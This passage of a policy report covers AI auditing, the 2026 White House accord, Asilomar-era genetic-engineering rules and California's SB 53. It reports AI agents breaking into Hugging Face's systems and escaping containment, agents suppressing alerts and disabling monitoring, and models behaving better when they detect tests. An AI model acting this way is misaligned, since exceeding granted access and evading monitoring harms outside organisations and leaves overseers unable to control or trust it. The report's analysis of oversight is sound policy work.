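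At level 1, the auditor relies mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Current practice reaches this level at best, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less of it on trust and looks at risks across the whole company, including internal deployment. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, and only at level 4 could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important.

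Even a good audit today can miss deliberate deception by the developer. A reform like Gujarat's wouldn't fix this, because it made auditors honest but left plants free to prepare for their visits. With frontier AI, the model itself may also behave better when it detects a test.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the facts behind them change, since a conclusion about a model can be out of date within days. To keep auditors independent, they would require them to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The Gujarat results suggest that changing how auditors are paid should come first, because the milder safeguards resemble those that had already failed there. Several co-authors work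 for organisations that evaluate AI systems and might gain from an audit requirement, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

Developers resist giving auditors deep access because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested how much difference access makes. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job, and varied each probe's level of access to the model, the number of queries it could make, and its size, which they used as a measure of the auditor's computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answers. Higher levels added the model's scores or probabilities for possible answers, and then its hidden layers, the intermediate calculations that lead to an answer.

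| Audit task | What helped most |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | More queries and a larger probe; access mattered less |
| Detect that a developer has passed off the model's response to a different input as the real one | Access to hidden layers, especially the early ones |
| Detect that a language model's answer is a lie | Access to one hidden layer; further layers added little |

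More access didn't always help the probe detect kinds of lies it hadn't been trained on, but making the probe larger did. Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another. A company that refuses to show an auditor its model's hidden layers might offer many more queries instead. That could be a good exchange for a bias audit, but it would be a bad one if the auditor suspects the company of tampering with the evidence.

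The exact trade-offs probably don't carry over to frontier audits. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and the lie detection task used four models with published weights. None of the tasks involved searching for a dangerous ability that nobody had thought of. Still, the findings suggest that no single level of access is right for all audits.

In practice, the company usually decides what outside investigators can examine and publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working in OpenAI's offices for six days, according to Goyal and colleagues. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

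In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to that of its own employees. These "embedded evaluators" could notice a danger while a model is still in training, which would avoid the common objection that audits come too late. A company would also find it harder to prepare for an inspector who is always there.

But an evaluator who spends years among a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and may hesitate to publish something that would end the arrangement. Boeing's delegated employees also had excellent access, but it wasn't enough to get a warning about MCAS to the FAA. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence and less access. Their experiments suggest using both, because outsiders can do some tasks well with enough queries. Embedded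 evaluators would also need a protected way to report to a regulator and a guarantee that the company can't remove them for using it.

Voluntary access can still be useful. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in October 2026, and OpenAI made changes in response.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

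The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones that the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

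The table compares this plan with the two older systems.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, experiment | New York | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The factory | A random draw | The employer | The AI company |
| Who pays? | The factory | A central fund, at a flat rate | The employer | The AI company, unless it arranges otherwise |
| Who sees the result? | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator, with 20% of readings repeated | Anyone who finds it, if the employer posts it | No dated commitment to publish it or give it to the government |
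| What follows from a bad result? | Fines or closure, but auditors hid many violations | The same penalties, with far fewer false reports | Nothing under this law; perhaps a lawsuit | No stated penalty |

On how auditors are chosen and paid, the accord is no better than Gujarat's old rules. It is weaker on the other two points, because Gujarat's regulator received every report and could close a plant. Under the accord, a bad result can be reported to the board committee, and directors who have read a warning may find it hard to ignore. But they also have a duty to the company, which may lose a lot of money by delaying a model.

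The deadlines are also in an odd order, because each company hires its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards, which it writes itself. The auditor might then find that the company follows its own rules perfectly but be unable to judge whether the rules are any good. Stan also points out that the deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, not to their work. A year-long audit could describe a model that few people still use.

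Frontier AI also has very few companies to audit, and this makes the conflict of interest worse. Suppose an auditor has *N* clients that are equally profitable, loses a client whenever it reports a serious problem, and loses all of them if someone catches it hiding one. If the chance of getting caught is *p*, hiding the problem costs the auditor *p* × *N* clients on average, and reporting it costs one client. Honesty pays only if

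> *p* > 1/*N*

An auditor with 15 clients has a reason to be honest if the chance of getting caught is above about 7%. With two clients, the chance has to be above 50%. Real auditors also care about their reputations and about the truth, so the formula overstates these thresholds. But it shows why the threat of losing a licence may deter less in an industry with six customers than in one with hundreds, and why taking away the client's power to dismiss the auditor would help so much.

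A government could copy most of the Gujarat reform. It could charge developers a levy, use the money to pay auditors a fixed rate, and assign them from a list of qualified firms. Random assignment would mean less with so few firms available, but developers still wouldn't choose their own auditors. A second team, perhaps from a government institute, could repeat a sample of the tests on a saved copy of the same model. This is easier in one respect than repeating a pollution reading, because a saved model doesn't change between visits. Repeating the tests would expose an auditor who had invented or softened a result, but if both teams used the same inadequate test, they would both get the same wrong answer.

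Some of this has begun to appear in legislation. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and some proposals in Congress would license evaluators. Requiring audits won't do much if the developer picks the auditor. Licensing mostly excludes incompetent or dishonest firms, and Gujarat's auditors were already licensed.

The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If a binding accord only made the present commitments compulsory, every company would have to hire an auditor but could still release a model the day after receiving an alarming report. To match Gujarat's system, the government would also have to receive the report and be able to delay the model's release until the company fixed the problem.

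## Genetic engineering: limits on research before harm was known

An auditor needs a standard to check against, and in medicine and aviation the standards were mostly written in response to deaths. In the 1970s, molecular biologists wrote standards for experiments that had not harmed anyone. The experiments used recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining DNA from one organism to a carrier, often a small loop of bacterial DNA called a plasmid. A host bacterium then copies the combined DNA each time it divides.

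### From one postponed experiment to a worldwide halt

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. The course's instructor phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the work. The worry was reasonable given how laboratories operated. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson recalls scientists handling viruses on open benches and sucking cultures by mouth into pipettes plugged with cotton. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, in 1975.

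In the summer of 1973, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, worked with Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer to copy frog DNA in bacteria. In *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), the historian Doogab Yi argues that this experiment increased the alarm and the commercial interest because it suggested that bacteria could copy genes from almost any animal.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They also asked the NIH to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential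 rather than demonstrated risk".

The halt had no legal force, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalls that it was "universally observed". Berg is not a neutral witness, but his claim is plausible because few laboratories could do these experiments, and anyone who broke the halt would have had trouble publishing the results.

About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They included 52 foreign scientists, 16 journalists and four lawyers, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976). James Watson, who had signed the letter, now heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks. The lawyers warned that if the scientists didn't act, less sympathetic people would act in their place (Michigan Public, 2025).

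The meeting ended the halt after seven months and replaced it with conditions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that most experiments go ahead with containment matched to the estimated risk. It also recommended that precautions be strictest at the start and that a few experiments remain on hold.

### How the 1976 guidelines worked

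The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They combined physical barriers, which keep organisms inside the laboratory, with biological ones, which make the organisms unlikely to survive if they get out.

| Level | What it required |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | The ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Limited access, no pipetting by mouth, precautions against airborne droplets |
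| P3 | Air pressure below that of the surrounding rooms, gloves, safety cabinets for all transfers |
| P4 | Airlocks, showers, sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, treatment of all air and waste |
| EK1 | A standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the gut |
| EK2 | A weakened system in which the foreign DNA survives outside the laboratory in no more than one in 100 million cells |
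| EK3 | An EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals and other environments |

Each experiment needed one level of each kind. In *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977), Maxine Singer, one of the organisers of Asilomar, explains how the NIH assigned them. A mixture of plant DNA fragments normally needed P2 and EK1, and a mixture from birds needed P3 and EK2. Primate DNA, which was the most likely to contain viruses that infect humans, needed either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could work with most primate DNA. A researcher who purified a fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could lower the containment by one step.

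Singer describes a typical laboratory accident as involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. Under the EK2 standard, if a worker swallowed 1,000, the chance that even one would perpetuate the foreign DNA was roughly 1 in 100,000. But 10 litres of dense culture can hold around 10 trillion bacteria, and at the same rate, about 100,000 would survive a spill. The guidelines therefore generally limited experiments with DNA known to make harmful products to less than 10 litres. They also banned some experiments at any scale, such as copying the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing modified organisms into the environment.

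### Who had to comply

The NIH enforced all this through its grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and describe the containment, a university committee certified the facilities, and the scientists who reviewed the application for the NIH checked both. The NIH gave no grant without approval, so it had the power to stop an experiment before it began. But most of the people checking were fellow scientists, and the agency also wanted to promote the research it was regulating.

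Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grants, but private companies were free to ignore them. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and none reached the floor of either chamber, according to Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Some states and towns acted instead. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a citizens' board studied the matter. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, had known nothing about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the work under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

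Companies could comply voluntarily, and by 1983 the NIH had registered the safety committees of 51 of them. Some asked the NIH for permission to exceed the 10-litre limit, for example to make human insulin. But the best-known breach happened at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Yi reports that scientists broke the rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology in such commercially driven races.

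### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH's advisory committee had begun drafting revisions to the agency's guidelines that spring, but the NIH did not issue them until December 1978, after two rounds of public comment. The revised guidelines lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some altogether.

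It also made later changes much faster. Anyone could propose a change, the NIH published the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, and the advisory committee voted on it. The agency then revised the guidelines about every three months. While it relaxed the containment requirements, it let more outsiders take part in the decisions. The advisory committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's committee needed at least two members from outside the institution.

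By the twentieth anniversary of Asilomar, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) contrasts this record with environmental rules that arrive only after a disaster or stay strict long after a risk has proved minimal. It recommends guidelines that start strict and change with the evidence.

Much of this favourable reading holds up. The scientists acted before any injury, said exactly which experiments they meant, and made the limits easy to undo. The guidelines also offered a way out of the evidence dilemma, because researchers could study the risks while the barriers were in place. The burden on research was fairly light. A few kinds of experiment stopped for seven months, and others needed expensive facilities for several years. Useful products took longer than scientists had predicted,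 but Berg attributes this to unexpected technical difficulties. There was also political damage, in what Fredrickson describes as half a decade of recriminations. In a 1977 television interview, Berg said raising the alarm had been right at the time but wouldn't say whether it would be right to do it again (Distillations).

But the experiments turned out to be harmless, so the case provides no evidence that the guidelines would have prevented a disaster. It also shows only that the NIH could loosen rules, as most researchers wanted. If the Falmouth workshop had found a serious danger, the agency would have had to tighten them against the wishes of its grantees, while companies were already investing in the technique.

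### What Asilomar left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. Berg and Singer say that leaving out the wider ethical and legal questions was deliberate, because time was short and those applications seemed remote. The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days, but it left out a danger that already existed. Matthew Cobb, who has written a history of genetic engineering, writes that the Soviet Union had recently started a secret biological weapons programme and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it (Cobb, 2025, *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*). Containment rules protect against accidents but cannot stop a government from deliberately making a dangerous organism.

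Critics also object to the choice of participants. The organisers briefly considered inviting scientists who could speak about social effects. One such scientist, Ethan Signer of MIT, proposed discussing eugenics and who should control research, and was not invited. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan argues that the conference reinforced the idea that only scientific experts should guide such rules (Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

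Involving more outsiders would not necessarily have made the rules stricter, since the citizens of Cambridge largely endorsed the scientists' version. When the NIH asked for comments on its draft in 1976, the ethicist Daniel Callahan argued that the benefit of the doubt should go to the "worriers" rather than the researchers, but he still found the guidelines reasonable. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer was less satisfied. He pointed out that nobody can recall an organism that reproduces, whereas a factory can stop making a pesticide such as DDT. Both comments appear in the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

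The scientists had financial interests too. In November 1974, during the halt, Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Berg learned of it before Asilomar and was horrified. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the whole exercise would have looked like a way of getting rich. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH guidelines appeared.

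### Embryo editing: a norm that one scientist ignored

Scientists have long agreed that nobody should yet try to change the genes that children inherit. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many researchers would not consider it without clear medical benefit and complete assurance of safety. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called it irresponsible to go ahead before researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

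In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He used CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited such pregnancies but set no criminal penalty. Several American scientists had known about the plan and some had advised against it, but none warned publicly. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

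He Jiankui's punishment may deter others, but it could not undo the edits, which the girls may pass on to their own children. He did not depend on a funder that insisted, as the NIH did in 1976, on checking experiments first. The tools were also so widespread that he could proceed even though nearly everyone else in the field held back.

### Mirror bacteria: a request not to build

Many of the molecules of life come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Mirror bacteria would use the opposite forms throughout. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally keep bacteria in check. They asked that nobody create mirror bacteria or fund work to create them unless strong evidence showed the bacteria to be safe. Some of the scientists had themselves been working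 towards mirror cells. The group estimated that building one would take at least a decade.

This goes further than the 1974 letter, which only postponed experiments that laboratories could already do. But the group did not object to individual mirror molecules, which could be used in long-lasting drugs.

In February 2025 about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary, with mirror life as one of the main subjects. The organisers published any statement that at least 10% of those attending endorsed, rather than holding a vote on a single set of rules as in 1975. One of these statements rejected the idea that mirror life is inevitable. Further meetings followed that year in Paris and Manchester. By then researchers were arguing mostly about where to set the limit on research. A mirror ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could produce drugs cheaply but would also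 be a large step towards a mirror cell. At the start of 2026, the limit still depended on funders and researchers choosing to respect it. That may be enough while no one can build the organism, but the He Jiankui case suggests that a voluntary limit won't be enough if building it gets easier.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Four conditions helped scientists to restrain themselves in 1974, and the later cases share only some of them.

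| Condition | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Embryo editing, 2018 | Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few laboratories able to do it | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly |
| One main funder | Yes, in the United States | No | No, but a few funders matter most | No |
| Modest commercial stakes | Yes, though growing | Moderate | Yes | No |
| A hazard that people can describe | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part |

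Frontier AI comes closest to meeting the first condition, since only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But those companies are in rival countries, and developers that publish their models' weights are only some months behind.

No funder of AI has the power that the NIH had. The NIH could refuse a grant without losing money, whereas investors in an AI company want the company to release products. Suppliers of chips and computing power could refuse to serve a developer, but they would lose sales.

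The commercial stakes are the biggest difference. Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies, partly because economic self-interest so often affects them. Cobb goes further, arguing that once large financial interests are involved in a technology such as AI, it is too late to do much to restrict its development. That is too pessimistic, because Congress imposed drug approval on an existing industry and the FAA limited how many aircraft Boeing could build. But both acted after accidents or deaths, so these examples don't support setting limits before any harm, which is what many who call for a pause in AI development want.

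Some AI hazards, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, are easy enough to describe that a developer can match its precautions to them. Anthropic loosely based its safety framework's levels on laboratory biosafety levels. But AI has no good equivalent of the weakened bacteria. Developers rely mainly on physical containment, such as restricted networks, and OpenAI's agents got past theirs.

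Rules on AI would also be harder to relax safely. The *E. coli* strain that the Falmouth workshop cleared in 1977 was still the standard strain years later, so the finding stayed useful. A frontier model may detect that it is being tested, and within months its developer will replace it with a more capable model that needs its own tests.

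## California's transparency law for frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to describe their precautions since January 2026. The state can't reject those precautions, whereas in 1976 the NIH could refuse to fund a laboratory until it had accepted the laboratory's precautions. SB 53 was the first US state law written specifically for frontier models, and it has influence well beyond California because most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there.

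### From a vetoed bill to a lighter one

In 2024 both chambers of the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for safety, undergo annual outside audits and remain able to shut a model down promptly (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three academics to lead a study of what the state should do instead.

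The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which was published in June 2025 and took no position on any particular bill. Bommasani and colleagues start from two problems: companies know far more about their models than anyone else but publish little of it, and the science of testing models is immature. They therefore recommend "evidence-generating policy", in which the state first makes companies disclose what they know and gives outsiders ways to check it, then uses the results to write better rules. This approach, which they call "trust but verify", is one answer to the evidence dilemma.

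They count modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, alongside observed harm, and they don't argue for waiting until people get hurt. They share Collingridge's concern that early choices become hard to change.

The legislature adopted much of the proposed disclosure but less of the verification. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. The final law doesn't, and legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to write detailed rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, finds a similar pattern across the states, which have passed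 modest laws that mirror what companies already do, while stronger ones have failed.

An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch". Its light touch probably helped it to move quickly, and it took effect only 15 months after Newsom vetoed its predecessor.

### What developers must do

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can't avoid the law by shifting work from pre-training to post-training. A smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs may still fall below the threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

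These duties concern "catastrophic risk". Under the law's definition, a single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve an AI model helping someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

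| What a large developer must produce | When | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A safety framework | Reviewed every year; the developer must publish any major change within 30 days and give its reasons | The public |
| A report on each new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | The public |
| A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
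| A report on each critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or in an emergency an authority such as the police |

A developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, and how it checks that those precautions are adequate before it releases the model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also cover its use of outside evaluators, its protection of unreleased weights against theft, its response to incidents, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The law does not specify what level of danger is unacceptable, but it requires the developer to follow the framework it has written.

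The release report must summarise the developer's risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer may report that none were. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they explain why.

The quarterly summaries are the most unusual part of SB 53, because most AI rules apply mainly at release. They give the state some information about a model that the public may never see. But the developer is summarizing its own assessments, and the law gives the state no right to repeat the tests.

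SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. A developer may not punish a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. Late amendments narrowed the group who qualify, as Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the monitoring didn't work would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects people who report illegal conduct, and plenty of dangerous conduct in AI development is legal.

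### What the state can do with a worrying report

Suppose a developer tells the state that a model it uses internally might help an amateur make a biological weapon, and a month later announces that it is releasing the model. The Office of Emergency Services can pass the warning to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The Attorney General can seek a fine if the developer has hidden the risk, misdescribed it or broken its own framework. But if the developer was honest and its framework allows the release, it has complied with SB 53. The state can't use the law to delay the release or demand another test.

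A developer that releases a model when the framework forbids it can be fined up to $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the fine, and a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. The company would probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits from customers or investors.

Brookings says the law's definition of catastrophic risk turns abstract safety debates into a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. This seems too generous, because the definition specifies which risks a developer must write about, but the developer decides how much of each risk is acceptable. Enforcing companies' own promises also gives them a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. The rule about publishing changes partly counteracts this, because a company that weakens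 its framework has to do so openly.

The cost to companies looks small. Start-ups below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, which weakens the objection from Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that SB 53 puts start-ups at a disadvantage. The industry's complaint about having to follow different rules in each state is more plausible.

### New York and Illinois

Two other states have passed laws on the same model. New York's is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is SB 315.

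| Law | Signed | In force | Main differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; no compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; no compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

New York's shorter deadline will help officials respond to an incident that is still going on, but developers won't have to report incidents that fall outside the definition. Illinois makes the bigger change by having someone other than the developer check whether the developer follows its framework. But the developer still writes the framework, and the lesson from Gujarat about who chooses and pays the auditor also applies.

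### The first year

Two reviews in autumn 2026 were broadly favourable. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Trust but Verify* (2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a critical first step. Singer was also a lead writer of the California report, so he helped design the approach under review.

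*Trust but Verify* still identifies some large gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that the government hears enough about serious incidents, and has no answer yet to AI systems that might fully automate AI research. The paper also treats some basic matters as choices the state still has to make, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Until officials settle the level of detail required, they will have trouble telling a poor framework from an illegal one.

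Experts in this field move between the companies, the funders and the state. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic. An adviser on the Carnegie report has joined OpenAI, and one of the report's writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under the law. These moves don't discredit the analysis, and the state office badly needs the expertise. But a law that relies on a small group of experts to judge companies' claims is vulnerable if many of them go on to work for those companies.

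In September, the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, made the most specific complaint about the quality of disclosures. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*.

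OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had published assessments of both models under its older internal Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. But the Midas Project says the older document doesn't include an assessment for loss of control, the risk most in the news at the time. The accusation is possible only because SB 53 turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty and made OpenAI publish it, so the law helped an outsider find a possible breach. The case also shows why companies have an incentive to promise less, since OpenAI would have faced no such accusation if it had never mentioned tiers.

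Incident reporting did worse. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said that the event did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
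- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth part covers near misses, and it covers only some of them. Unlike aviation's reporting system, SB 53 mostly requires reports only after people have been hurt.

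OpenAI disclosed the break-in anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, said Newsom had been wrong to choose the narrower one. SB 1047 defined incidents more broadly and would probably have required a report, but it is less clear that it would have prevented the break-in. A shutdown switch is useful only if someone notices the problem, and the Attorney General says this intrusion lasted about two and a half days.

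In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, asked California to extend it. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information. It admitted that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports the suspicion that rivals would find such costs harder to absorb. Burdening rivals may be part of OpenAI's motive, but the proposal would close a gap in the law.

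On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026), both of which are much older than SB 53. Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation and for court orders to make the company change its practices. Such orders are a more powerful remedy than SB 53's fines. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

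The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had made only 27 public. No court has tested these figures, and the two counts may not define an incident the same way. If they do, OpenAI had disclosed about a third of the incidents to the public. The state got the larger number from a formal investigation that included a subpoena to the company.

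Boone adds that the complaint mentions a separate disclosure by OpenAI that agents it was using internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. This looks closer to the fourth kind of critical safety incident, though a lawyer could dispute whether the agents deceived anyone or raised the risk of a catastrophe. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has reported such an event to the state, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. This difficulty resembles the null compliance under New York's law on hiring software.

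Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* proposes judging SB 53 by the value of the information it produces, and warns that routine filings could push legislators towards heavier tools. California has already begun to consider some. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors inside companies, shutdown switches and wider incident reporting. By November the state had passed laws to create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029, though neither requires developers to be audited. In December legislators introduced several stronger bills, and PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a plan to station independent auditors inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses one of the new bills,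 AB 1, saying it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been originally.

### Anthropic asks for more than transparency

Anthropic supported all three state laws. In a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive wrote that measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible."

Amodei explains the earlier position much as the California report does. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might eventually cause harm autonomously or help people make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so it supported disclosure instead of a detailed law. Amodei thinks it is now time for binding rules, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations in April.

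In the essay, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. A public agency would do the testing, or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei bases the proposal on the FAA's certification of aircraft, but he acknowledges that AI may later need stricter treatment, closer to that of nuclear material.

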